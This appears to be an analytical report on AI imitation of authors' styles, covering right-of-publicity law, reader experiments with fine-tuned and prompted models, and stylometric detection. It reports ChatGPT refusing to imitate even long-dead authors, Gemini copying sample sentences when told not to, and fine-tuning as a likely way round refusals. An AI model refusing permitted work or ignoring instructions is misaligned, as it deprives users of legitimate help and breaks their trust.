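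He would probably have a harder time than Midler, because people use a voice to tell who is singing, but they rarely identify an author by style alone and look at the cover instead. When the singer Tom Waits sued Frito-Lay over an imitation of his voice, the trial judge told jurors that listeners had to have believed Waits was singing, and that being reminded of him was not enough. Most pastiche only reminds readers of the author, and much of the fun depends on their knowing that someone else wrote it.

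Protecting King's style would also restrict other novelists far more than protecting Midler's voice restricts other singers, who can still sing the song in their own voices.

Copyright law is also an obstacle. The court allowed Midler's claim partly because the sound of a voice can't be copyrighted. King's style, by contrast, exists in books that copyright covers, and copyright law is designed to leave style free for anyone to use. A judge could decide that federal law bars states from restricting that use.

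The court hearing Angwin's case has already applied New York's statute to AI voices. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) considered claims by voice actors whose recordings Lovo had used to clone their voices. Lovo sold the clones under invented names, "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). The judge rejected most of the actors' trademark and copyright claims but let them proceed under sections 50 and 51. So a New York plaintiff may not need her name to appear on the product if the seller has taken her voice. But "voice" in the statute means the sound of a person speaking, so a judge would have to interpret the word figuratively to cover an author's literary voice.

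### Living authors, dead authors and their heirs

Copyright lasts for decades after an author's death, so it gives little reason to treat living authors differently from recently dead ones. The right of publicity began as a privacy right, and in some states it still ends at death. In early July, No Latency found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but imitated dead ones. That pattern fits the right of publicity better than copyright.

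Other states let heirs inherit the right. California protects a dead person's name for 70 years and Indiana for 100. Tennessee protects it for ten years, and for longer if the heirs keep using the name commercially. New York created its right in 2021, and it lasts 40 years for people who lived in the state and died after the law took effect. Joan Didion, who died in Manhattan that December, is covered until 2061, but John Steinbeck, who died there in 1968, is not covered. Ray Bradbury died in Los Angeles in 2012, so California protects his name until 2082.

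The estates of dead writers on Grammarly's list may therefore have claims that Angwin's claim under New York law does not cover. bell hooks, for example, died in Kentucky, which forbids commercial use of a public figure's name without the estate's consent for 50 years after the person's death.

A company that did not want to check where each author had lived could refuse requests for anyone who died recently. That might explain why ChatGPT later refused to imitate Steinbeck. It is a poor explanation for the refusal to imitate Agatha Christie, who died in England, where the law recognises no general right of publicity. It cannot explain the refusal to imitate Charles Dickens, who has been dead longer than any of the fixed terms. Copyright remains the better explanation for the refusals of late July.

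### Bills on digital replicas

Angwin wants Congress to create a federal right of publicity. In an essay excerpted in FlowingData's *Why Sue Grammarly* (2026), she calls the proposals so far "too narrow". Senators reintroduced the main one, the NO FAKES Act, in 2025. It would forbid AI-generated "digital replicas" of people without their consent. Rothman points out that the bill covers only a person's "voice or visual likeness", so it might not help Angwin, whose complaint concerns her name. It is even less likely to cover prose in her style.

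State legislatures have also concentrated on faces and sound. In October 2025 California made it easier to get a court order under section 3344. In December New York extended its rules on replicas of dead performers and required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, according to Schneider. None of the 2025 or 2026 measures that Rothman, Schneider and Authors Alliance discuss covers written style.

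Rothman and Authors Alliance both think that existing law can deal with Grammarly and that a hasty federal law could make things worse. Rothman objects to the NO FAKES Act mainly because it would let other people authorise a replica of someone without ensuring that the person had knowingly agreed. She also wants the law to leave room for writing in another's style "where there is no confusion about source or endorsement".

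Courts could widen the right before legislators do. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that country singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have sued the music generator Suno for exploiting their "identifying attributes". If a judge accepts that the phrase covers more than the sound of a singer's voice, authors will have a stronger argument that the right protects their prose style.

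### A private pastiche and a product with a name on it

Mehrotra told Patel that Expert Review offered "exactly the same experience" as asking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to recommend experts and draw on their work for feedback. The text might well be the same, but the two cases differ in who brings in the name and why. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) describes the issue in Angwin's case as what happens when someone's identity "becomes part of what is being sold".

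A user who asks ChatGPT for a ghost story in Stephen King's style to read to friends supplies King's name and knows that King did not write the story. OpenAI has not chosen King, advertised him or put his name on the result. A lawyer for King could still argue that OpenAI trades on his name because it charges for a service that responds to it. OpenAI would be much closer to Grammarly's position if it added a "Write with Stephen King" button for paying subscribers.

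Publishing the story need not change this if the writer labels it honestly. New York's statute generally exempts creative works, and California protects uses that add enough of the artist's own creation. In 2001, California's supreme court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with conventional drawings of the Three Stooges, because the drawings added too little beyond the comedians' fame. A new story with new characters adds much more than those drawings did.

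The clearest violation is selling a book under the name of someone who did not write it. In 2023 the publishing expert Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she believed a chatbot had written. Her name on the cover was enough to mislead buyers, whether or not the text imitated her style. ChatGPT's refusals would do little to prevent this, because a seller can ask for an ordinary book on the same subject and add the name afterwards.

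## Experiments in which readers judged AI imitations

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of the same authors by trained writers and AI models. Readers chose between the imitations without knowing which were written by AI. Those with literary training clearly preferred the human imitations to those that AI models wrote from a prompt, but they preferred the AI imitations when the researchers first trained a model on the author's books.

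### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, almost all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. The researchers and five doctoral students in English chose 50 authors to imitate, among them Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie, Ernest Hemingway and Stephen King. Three writers imitated each author; they were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit. For each imitation, the writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage, then wrote a version of that passage in up to 450 words.

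The AI models did the same task in two ways. In one, in-context prompting, the researchers gave the writers' instructions and samples to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had only the prompt and whatever they had learned about the author in their original training.

For fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, the researchers bought the e-books of 30 living authors from their list, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. For the invented novelist Joan Pettifer, one training example might pair "A man waits for a late bus and takes the delay as an insult" with her sentences about Colin. After training on hundreds of such pairs, the model should be able to write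 a new scene in her style from a summary. King was not among the 30, so the study tested only prompted imitations of him.

The researchers kept the passage to be imitated out of the training data and replaced any output that copied from it. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical errors in the fine-tuned passages. That gave the AI a small advantage if nobody corrected the human writers' work too.

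The 28 writers then judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated readers recruited online from the United States and Britain. To judge quality, a reader saw one human and one AI passage and chose the better written. To judge style, the reader also saw the author's original and chose the imitation closer to it. Readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations. This left 10,920 judgments. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

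### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passages over the human ones, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse, but the size of the ratio is easy to misread.

Trained readers comparing fine-tuned passages for style produced an odds ratio of 8.16. This does not mean that they chose the AI eight times as often. Suppose they chose the AI passage 74 times in 100 and the human passage 26 times. The odds of choosing the AI are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing 2.85 by 0.35 gives about 8.1, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. An odds ratio of eight therefore describes readers who chose the AI slightly less than three times as often. In general:

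share choosing AI = √OR ÷ (1 + √OR)

The table gives both measures. The paper reports the percentages for fine-tuning, and those for prompting follow from the formula.

| AI method | Readers | Question | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context prompting | Trained | Style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% |
| In-context prompting | Trained | Quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% |
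| In-context prompting | General | Style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% |
| In-context prompting | General | Quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% |
| Fine-tuning | Trained | Style | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% |
| Fine-tuning | Trained | Quality | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | General | Style | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | General | Quality | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

The researchers describe the trained readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI passages as "six- to eight-fold". These readers chose the human passage a little over 70 per cent of the time, which is still a clear preference.

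General readers split evenly on the style of prompted passages, but this probably doesn't mean that the imitations were as close as the human ones. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these readers scored 0.10 and the trained readers 0.58. Agreement that low is typical of people who can't tell which passage is closer. With passages from fine-tuned models, the general readers chose the AI four times in five, so they were evidently responding to some difference.

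Fine-tuning improved trained readers' judgements of style much more than their judgements of quality. Their 58 per cent preference for the fine-tuned model on quality is the least secure of the favourable results, since its interval runs from about 52 to 63 per cent. Overall, they found the model much better than their fellow writers at imitating style and slightly better at writing.

With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned model won more than half the comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on quality. The researchers had 22 books by Haruki Murakami to train on and only two by Tony Tulathimutte, an American novelist and story writer, but authors with more text were not noticeably easier to imitate. A writer early in her career may therefore be about as easy to imitate as one who has published many books.

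The result held for 28 of the 30 authors. This consistency matters because the researchers used only one fine-tuned passage per author, so half of the experiment rests on 30 pieces of AI writing, each judged by dozens of readers. The published intervals account for differences among readers but not for the chance that a passage was unusually good. That might explain the result for one author, but it is unlikely to explain it for 28.

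### Detection and cost

Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91 per cent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged a human passage at the strict threshold the researchers used. The 3 per cent represents one passage out of 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 17 per cent, but the difference between prompting and fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance.

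Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed habits common to chatbots, such as clichés. Among prompted passages, trained readers liked a passage less the more likely Pangram rated it to be AI-written, while general readers hardly minded. This penalty largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Readers may also have preferred the fine-tuned model's passages because it had learned Atwood's or Murakami's habits.

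Detection has improved since then. *Frontier models need only one text* (1 December 2026) found that current general-purpose models, given a simple prompt, recognise AI text about as well as a recent version of Pangram. Two of them also correctly named the company behind 98 per cent of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The 3 per cent figure comes from an earlier generation of detectors, and text from a model trained on one novelist's books may be easier to detect now.

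The cost comparison is the study's weakest number. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words at $81, with a range of $25 to $276. They estimate that their MFA writers would earn $25,000 for the same number of words, so the AI text costs 99.7 per cent less. The $25,000 assumes 25 cents a word, which matches the study's pay of $75 per passage if a passage is 300 words long.

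The $81 pays only for 100,000 words of raw text. The models wrote short passages from summaries of scenes that a published author had invented. A book of that length would take more than 220 such passages, and somebody would have to plan each one, join them and remove the contradictions. The researchers say their figure leaves out this work. If the work cost $8,000, the saving would fall to about 68 per cent, which would still be large enough to interest a publisher.

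The comparison understates the AI's cost advantage when more than one book is produced, because the training is paid for only once. Generating another 100,000 words costs about $3, while a human writer would expect to be paid again.

### What readers noticed and what the writers said

Two of the three researchers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon, returned to the experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). They used the same 28 writers and a smaller panel of 131 general readers, so the paper is not an independent replication. It adds an analysis of the readers' reasons for their judgments and interviews with 21 of the writers.

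The main comparison was flawed because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Trained readers' verdicts suggest that the fine-tuned passages did not do better simply because GPT-4o was the best of the three models. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon took the majority verdict of three trained readers on each pair, prompted GPT-4o won 12 per cent of the time, below the 17 per cent average for all three models. Fine-tuning raised its win rate about fivefold. Among general readers, GPT-4o's prompted and fine-tuned passages did not differ significantly in success, which suggests that plain prompting had already given these readers most of what they wanted.

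General readers tended to praise a passage because it "flows well" or was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations and pointed to particular sentences, images or shifts in the narrator's point of view. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Very long sentences are among the best-known features of Wallace's prose, so a reader who dislikes them may prefer the less faithful imitation. This is a reason to consider the results for style and quality separately.

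Trained readers could be just as specific in praising the AI. They liked the slang and profanity that the model had picked up from Tulathimutte, which contrasted with ChatGPT's usual politeness. When the fine-tuned model imitated the Dominican-American novelist Junot Díaz, they liked its jokes, which mixed Spanish and English. Gemini, when prompted to imitate Díaz, had written in an oddly poetic voice full of clichés.

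A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty told the writers which passages AI had written and interviewed each for about an hour. One said she was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognising AI. Another began looking for the part of his work that no machine could mimic, asking, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third suspected that he or she had been judging "primarily for just readability" and had passed over stranger, more original writing.

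The writers were reacting only to pairs of passages in which AI had won, although trained readers preferred the human passage in most comparisons with prompted AI. Each writer received 15 pairs before the interview. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. The interviews are good evidence of how it feels to lose to a machine, but the full results would probably have shaken the writers' confidence less.

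The writers disagreed about their prospects. One worried most about new authors, who would have to compete with AI and one another in a market where they were already treated badly. Another expected novelists to survive because "people like to have a name attached to things". Several wanted publishers to disclose the use of AI in a book, and one proposed to "lobby for super strong copyright law".

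### How far the results reach

The models beat MFA writers who were imitating Atwood or Murakami. The researchers left out the novelists' own writing because readers might have recognised it or found it online. They also admit that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics, since their programmes train them to develop their own voices. The fine-tuned models were trained on an author's complete works, whereas the writers were given 20 passages, plus whatever they had read for themselves.

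The test also mixed style with story, because the imitators had to retell existing scenes. In a passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad*, a speaker calls a refuge for escaped slaves a delusion and then calls America a greater one. The fine-tuned model and one of the human writers both opened their versions with Whitehead's own first sentence, "Valentine Farm is a delusion". The overlap in wording was low overall, but an imitation that follows a scene's characters and events takes more from a book than a pastiche about new people would. The original author had also already invented the story for both the model and the human writers, whereas a user who asks ChatGPT for a new story in King's style wants the model to invent one.

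A 450-word passage can show whether a model can imitate an author's sentences, but not whether it can build a plot or keep a character consistent for 300 pages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not do that unaided, though the researchers thought it was only a matter of time before models could. All three are now several generations old. Newer models might do better from a prompt alone, which could have narrowed or closed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) prompted GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro to imitate individual reviewers, measured the results by computer and found only a partial match.

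Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as independent support a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI. That is close to the 57 per cent of general readers who preferred prompted passages for quality. But the quiz's readers chose to take part, and the result depends on which passages the newspaper picked. Having more readers doesn't solve either problem.

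The general readers in the main study were also volunteers. The researchers paid them about $15 an hour to read closely, and none of them bought anything. Preferring one of two short passages is very different from paying for a novel, which people also choose for the author's name, the subject, the reviews or a friend's advice. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which is slightly closer to real behaviour, found that chatbot users already generate a great deal of fiction. It is still unknown how much of that fiction replaces books they would otherwise have bought.

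### What ChatGPT's refusal leaves open

In the prompting half of the experiment, the models received 20 sample passages, an expert description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the scene. A person who types "write a scene in the style of Stephen King" gives ChatGPT none of these. The refusal therefore blocks a weaker method than the one whose output trained readers rejected more than 70 per cent of the time, at least when the models were of GPT-4o's generation.

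General readers preferred the prompted passages for quality but showed no preference for their style. They may like smooth, clear AI prose, whoever it is supposed to resemble, in which case the substitute ChatGPT offers when it refuses could please them just as much. The experiment couldn't test this because it included no AI passages written without an author in mind. Adding some would be the most useful change for finding out what users lose when ChatGPT refuses.

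The strongest imitations came from outside the ChatGPT app. The researchers produced them by fine-tuning GPT-4o on books they supplied, through OpenAI's service for developers. A refusal in the chatbot doesn't affect a model that a customer has fine-tuned. Even if OpenAI had built the refusal into the underlying model, fine-tuning on hundreds of requests for one author's style, each followed by a page of that author's prose, would probably undo the refusal for that author.

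OpenAI is now phasing out fine-tuning, apparently for everyone and not just for people imitating authors. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. It is scheduled to retire the version of GPT-4o used in the study on 14 January 2027.

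The July cut-off came two weeks before No Latency published its audit of ChatGPT's refusals, but the timing is poor evidence that the cut-off and the refusals share a motive. OpenAI announced the timetable in May, and it applies equally to companies that fine-tune models for unrelated tasks, such as sorting invoices. No reason for the closure appears in the schedule.

No published rule on authors' styles seems to apply to OpenAI's fine-tuning service while it remains available. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for developers, presents the method as a way to get "your desired style and content". OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model for problems such as hate, propaganda, sexual content and instructions for illicit acts, and blocks a model that fails too often. Imitating Margaret Atwood convincingly would not make a model fail on any of those grounds.

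The contracts deal with rights in the books instead. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use its services in ways that infringe other people's rights. OpenAI's promise to cover customers against infringement claims does not apply if the customer "did not have the right to use" the fine-tuning files. A start-up that trained a model on pirated novels would therefore have to pay its own legal bills, another expense not included in the $81. A novelist who still held the rights to her own books could train a model on them without this problem.

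OpenAI also cannot end the practice by itself, because other companies' models can be fine-tuned too. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and models from Google and DeepSeek, and found that this training can make them reproduce passages from copyrighted books verbatim. The main study's claim that fine-tuning produces "non-verbatim" writing was true of the passages the researchers checked, but it may not hold for every fine-tuned model.

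### Proposals to limit imitation

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on one author's copyrighted books to imitate that author should not count as fair use. They see a stronger case for fair use with general-purpose models, which have many uses that don't compete with any particular writer. As a compromise, they propose letting companies train such models on copyrighted books if the companies prevent the models from producing "non-parodic imitations" of individual authors.

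ChatGPT's refusals in July 2026 came close to this proposal and, for Charles Dickens, went further. The exception for parody would be hard to apply, because ChatGPT would have to decide whether an exaggerated King story mocks him or only imitates him. The researchers concede that users can get around refusals by rewording their requests, and that training a model to avoid imitation may not work for every style.

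The researchers also suggest that courts could make fair use depend on prominent disclosure that AI wrote the text. Readers who knew this might choose it less often, but the experiment can't show whether they would, because nobody knew the source of a passage while judging it. The researchers point out that readers might still choose AI writing if its price is low. If an AI thriller costs $2 and a human one $15, some people will buy the AI thriller despite a prominent label.

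The main objection to these proposals is that they would give authors control over something copyright does not protect. Judge William Alsup compared AI to a person who reads and emulates the classics. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call this comparison "fundamentally wrong" because "humans read; AI systems copy", and add that a model can absorb 20 novels in three or four hours.

Their answer explains why a company might need permission to copy the books, but not why the remedy should cover style. If OpenAI had licensed every novel it trained on, the complaint about copying would disappear, but the imitations would read the same. The 28 writers in the study also imitated living authors for money, and nobody suggests they needed permission.

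The researchers also go too far when they say their results contradict Judge Vince Chhabria's view that famous authors would lose few sales. That view depends on readers knowing who wrote a book, but the experiment hid the names. It shows that a fine-tuned model can compete with trained human imitators when readers judge only the text, which should worry a new novelist, whose name sells few books, more than a famous one like Stephen King. To test Chhabria's argument, researchers would have to show readers the authors' names and the prices, then see which books they bought.

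## Computer measurements of how close the imitations come

Software can tell most chatbot imitations from the author's own writing, including many that readers would accept as genuine. Researchers have published several such measurements since 2024, but apparently none cover the texts ChatGPT has offered since it began refusing. Most use stylometry, which counts common words and largely ignores what a reader would mention, such as jokes or imagery.

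### A small example of the method

A novelist uses common words such as "the", "and" and "who" at fairly steady rates from story to story, while a word like "launderette" depends on what the story is about. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) explains that stylometry assumes such habits are stable and largely unconscious. The best-known measure, Burrows' Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, compares these rates.

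Suppose ChatGPT has imitated Joan Pettifer, an invented novelist. A researcher counts how often three words appear per 1,000 words in her novels, in the imitation and in a large collection of other novels.

| Word | Average novel | Standard deviation | Pettifer | ChatGPT | Pettifer's score | ChatGPT's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 8 | 58 | 54 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 | 35 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
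| who | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

The standard deviation shows how much novels usually differ in their use of a word. To get a score, the researcher subtracts the average from the count and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, "the" would outweigh "who" simply because it is more common. Delta is the average gap:

Δ = (0.5 + 2.0 + 0.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83

ChatGPT reproduces Pettifer's habit of interrupting a sentence with a "who" clause, but it uses "and" far too often. Real studies count how often each of hundreds of words appears, so one odd habit affects the result less.

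Whether 0.83 is close depends on what it is compared with. If three other comic novelists are all more than 1.2 away from the imitation, Pettifer is its nearest author. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses Delta this way to pick the most likely author from a list of candidates. But if Pettifer's own novels are never more than 0.4 apart, the imitation is too far away to be hers. Other researchers train software to separate human writing from AI writing. The software may do this by recognising a chatbot's habits, so its results may not show how close a text is to Pettifer's.

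### Imitations of famous authors

In 2024 a team at Washington University in St. Louis, led by Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll, asked GPT to write original works in the styles of ten nineteenth-century authors, including Charles Dickens, Jane Austen and Mark Twain. According to WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors*, the team built a classifier from 207 features, such as sentence length and word frequency, and ran it on more than 40,000 pieces of writing. The best version told real texts from generated ones with 99 per cent accuracy. The university does not name the model, but the date suggests GPT-4o or an older model.

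GPT's imitations of Twain passed as genuine far more often than its imitations of anyone else, though not necessarily most of the time. An accuracy of 99 per cent allows about 400 errors in 40,000 texts. If 2,000 of the texts were imitations of Twain and the classifier made all its errors on them, it would still have caught four out of five.

Kirilloff and Carroll suspect that GPT learned Austen and Dickens partly from fan fiction, reader reviews and modern retellings, whereas most online text associated with Twain is by Twain. They had not yet tested this idea, which they call "noise theory". Twain has had plenty of imitators and adapters too, so the theory may be wrong. If it is right, a much-discussed author such as Stephen King could be harder to imitate than a less famous one.

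For the study of Whitman, Wordsworth, Obama and Trump, Alsadhan used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between December 2024 and March 2025. Each model wrote 300 poems per poet and 3,000 tweets per politician. The prompts gave only a name and a topic, much as an ordinary user would. One classifier, which worked from the raw text, distinguished imitations from genuine writing with a reported accuracy of at least 90 per cent for every pairing of author and model. The lowest reported accuracy was 90.2 per cent, for GPT-4o's imitations of Wordsworth, though the paper's breakdown of the errors implies about 85 per cent.

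A second classifier used only eight measures of each text and did almost as well on the poems. One of these measures was perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the next word easy to predict. Wordsworth's poems had a median perplexity of 111, compared with 62 for GPT-4o's imitations. Alsadhan considers perplexity the main sign that a poem is an imitation, but other measures must also matter, because Claude's imitations matched both poets on perplexity and the eight-measure classifier was still right more than 95 per cent of the time.

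Claude's imitations were too cheerful and too similar to one another. On a standard readability scale from 0 to 100, the middle half of Whitman's poems spans 55 points, while the middle half of Claude's spans 15. A single poem of average difficulty could easily be Whitman's, but three hundred in a row would vary too little in difficulty to be his.

These classifiers separate genuine texts from imitations, but they don't show whether an imitation of Whitman is any closer to Whitman than to another poet. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) comes closer to testing this. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 96 short accounts of a Paris bus journey in the styles of Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. Software trained on the three authors' books then assigned each passage to one of them. It was correct for 97 per cent of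 genuine passages and 66 per cent of imitations. GPT-4o's imitations scored lowest, at 56 per cent, but guessing would have scored 33 per cent, so the models had clearly moved the accounts some way towards the right author's style.

### Stock phrases and shared habits

Repetition is probably one of the things that make chatbot writing detectable. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compares about 31,000 words of a "memoir" that ChatGPT generated in 2022 with about as many from the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*. Distinct four-word sequences made up 99 per cent of all such sequences in Adams and 76 per cent in the memoir, where "as an AI" occurs 110 times. In two mixed collections of 8 million words each, the figures were 89 per cent for human writing and 69 per cent for AI.

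The memoir is poor evidence about pastiche because it comes from the first version of ChatGPT, does not imitate Adams, and has an AI narrator, who has reason to say "as an AI". Variety is also not the same as quality. Distinct four-word sequences make up only 42 per cent of Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, and the repetition in Pettifer's "The bus was late. The bus was late most days" would lower her score too. The larger collections are better evidence that chatbots rely on stock phrases, though they mix the output of many models and prompts.

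Alsadhan summarizes a similar result from O'Sullivan (2025), *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*. Under Burrows' Delta, the AI texts formed tight clusters, apart from the more varied human ones. However, in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) found that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people whose emails, text messages and social media posts it imitated. This helped software reject the imitations.

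*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports the results most favourable to the models. The researchers gave 16 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the first 500 words of British and Czech texts to continue, without naming an author to imitate. They compared each continuation with the real one on scales such as how narrative or conversational it was. Because the two parts of a human text also differ, they measured the models' drift against that variation. Most models drifted in similar directions, for example towards drier, more informational English, but some came very close to the original. However, these scales describe a kind of writing more than a particular writer, so a model could match a ghost story on all of them without sounding like King.

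### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and others in December 2025 and January 2026. Researchers gave each model three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. The 100 reviewers had unusually consistent styles, which should have made imitation easier, since the models imitated consistent writers best.

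The researchers measured closeness with a neural network trained to place texts by the same author near each other. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average and two by different people 0.37, and a cutoff of 0.26 best separated the two groups. GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.45 from the reviews of the person they imitated, which is further than the average review by someone else. None of them were within the cutoff, and only 2.5 per cent of Claude's were.

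Gemini was the best mimic by distance alone, succeeding with 32.5 per cent, but it did so largely by copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples, and 690 even when the prompt forbade copying. Genuine reviews by the same person, divided into two groups, had only 58 exact matches.

Results for Amazon reviewers may not apply to novelists, since a model may have learned far more from King's books than from three reviews of kitchen equipment. Two other papers from 2026 study longer or more personal writing. In *Voice Under Revision*, models including GPT-5.4 rewrote personal narratives and changed them in consistent directions, most of all in their function words and vocabulary. Wilkens, in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, reports a first, limited success in generating fiction that falls within the range of admired human novels.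 That range includes many novelists, so a text can fall within it without resembling any one of them. None of these studies covers GPT-5.6 Sol or the GPT-6 models that replaced it.

### What "exact style" could mean

In the invented example, ChatGPT uses "and" 35 times per 1,000 words and Pettifer uses it 25 times. In a 450-word passage, that comes to about 16 uses instead of 11. No reader would notice, but software can add up hundreds of such differences. Readers do notice details that a count of function words doesn't include, such as place names. One of GPT's Twain imitations has the sun "casting long shadows against the sleepy town of St. Petersburg", and anyone who has read *Tom Sawyer* will recognise the town.

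In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens fine-tuned a model on period prose until its output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic historical writing.

ChatGPT's refusal to write in an author's "exact style" is hard to interpret. If "exact" means that software would attribute the text to the author, the rule forbids almost nothing, because OpenAI's models have mostly failed such tests when given only a prompt. An author's style also varies between books, so even Pettifer has no single exact style. The refusals make more sense if "exact" means that a reader would recognise the author, but that covers most competent pastiche. Readers may also disagree about how close an imitation is. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers without literary training barely agreed on which of two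 imitations was closer.

OpenAI could replace this judgement with a computer-measured limit on how close an imitation may come. Going by the results for Amazon reviews, such a limit would allow nearly every pastiche, and the texts it blocked would mostly be ones that copy whole sentences.

### A before-and-after test of ChatGPT

Stylometry is more useful for comparing two large sets of texts than for judging one. It could therefore help show whether ChatGPT's substitutes are further from an author's style than its earlier imitations were. A researcher would need stories that ChatGPT wrote in the author's style before July 2026, and the substitutes it now offers for the same prompts. Agatha Christie would be a good choice, because ChatGPT refused to imitate her in July and her early crime books are free to use in the United States. After deleting the refusals and any lists of "hallmarks",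 the researcher would measure how far the style of each set is from that of Christie's books.

One story per set would be too few. If an author uses "the" 58 times per 1,000 words, chance will typically shift the rate in a 750-word story by eight or nine per 1,000, about one standard deviation in the table above. Pooling 20 stories cuts the shift to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

ChatGPT's ordinary prose may also have changed in the meantime. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) treats each model's word frequencies as something like a personal style, and compares models from 2024 and 2026. A newer model might move towards Christie or away from her for reasons that have nothing to do with the refusals. The researcher should therefore also collect stories from the same prompts with the author's name removed, and calculate how much closer the name brings the text:

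gain = distance of plain story − distance of story requested in Christie's style

Suppose that before July the plain stories were 1.6 from Christie and the imitations 0.9, so asking for Christie brought the stories 0.7 closer to her. Suppose that now the plain stories are 1.4 away and the substitutes 1.2, so asking brings them only 0.2 closer. The substitutes are only 0.3 farther from Christie than the imitations were, but the effect of asking for her has shrunk by 0.5.

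Measuring the distance from ChatGPT's substitutes to Dorothy L. Sayers and Margery Allingham, who wrote detective novels in the same period as Christie, would also help show whether ChatGPT now keeps only the genre. If it does, the substitutes should be roughly as close to Sayers and Allingham as to Christie. Counting matching sentences would guard against the problem with Gemini.

The test could miss a real change if ChatGPT's old imitations were hardly closer to Christie than its plain stories, because the measured closeness could then fall only slightly. The French study suggests this may not be a problem, since GPT-4o's rewritings did lean towards the right author. The test could also miss a change if a substitute dropped the devices that readers notice but kept much the same word frequencies, so readers who don't know which set is which should judge both as well.

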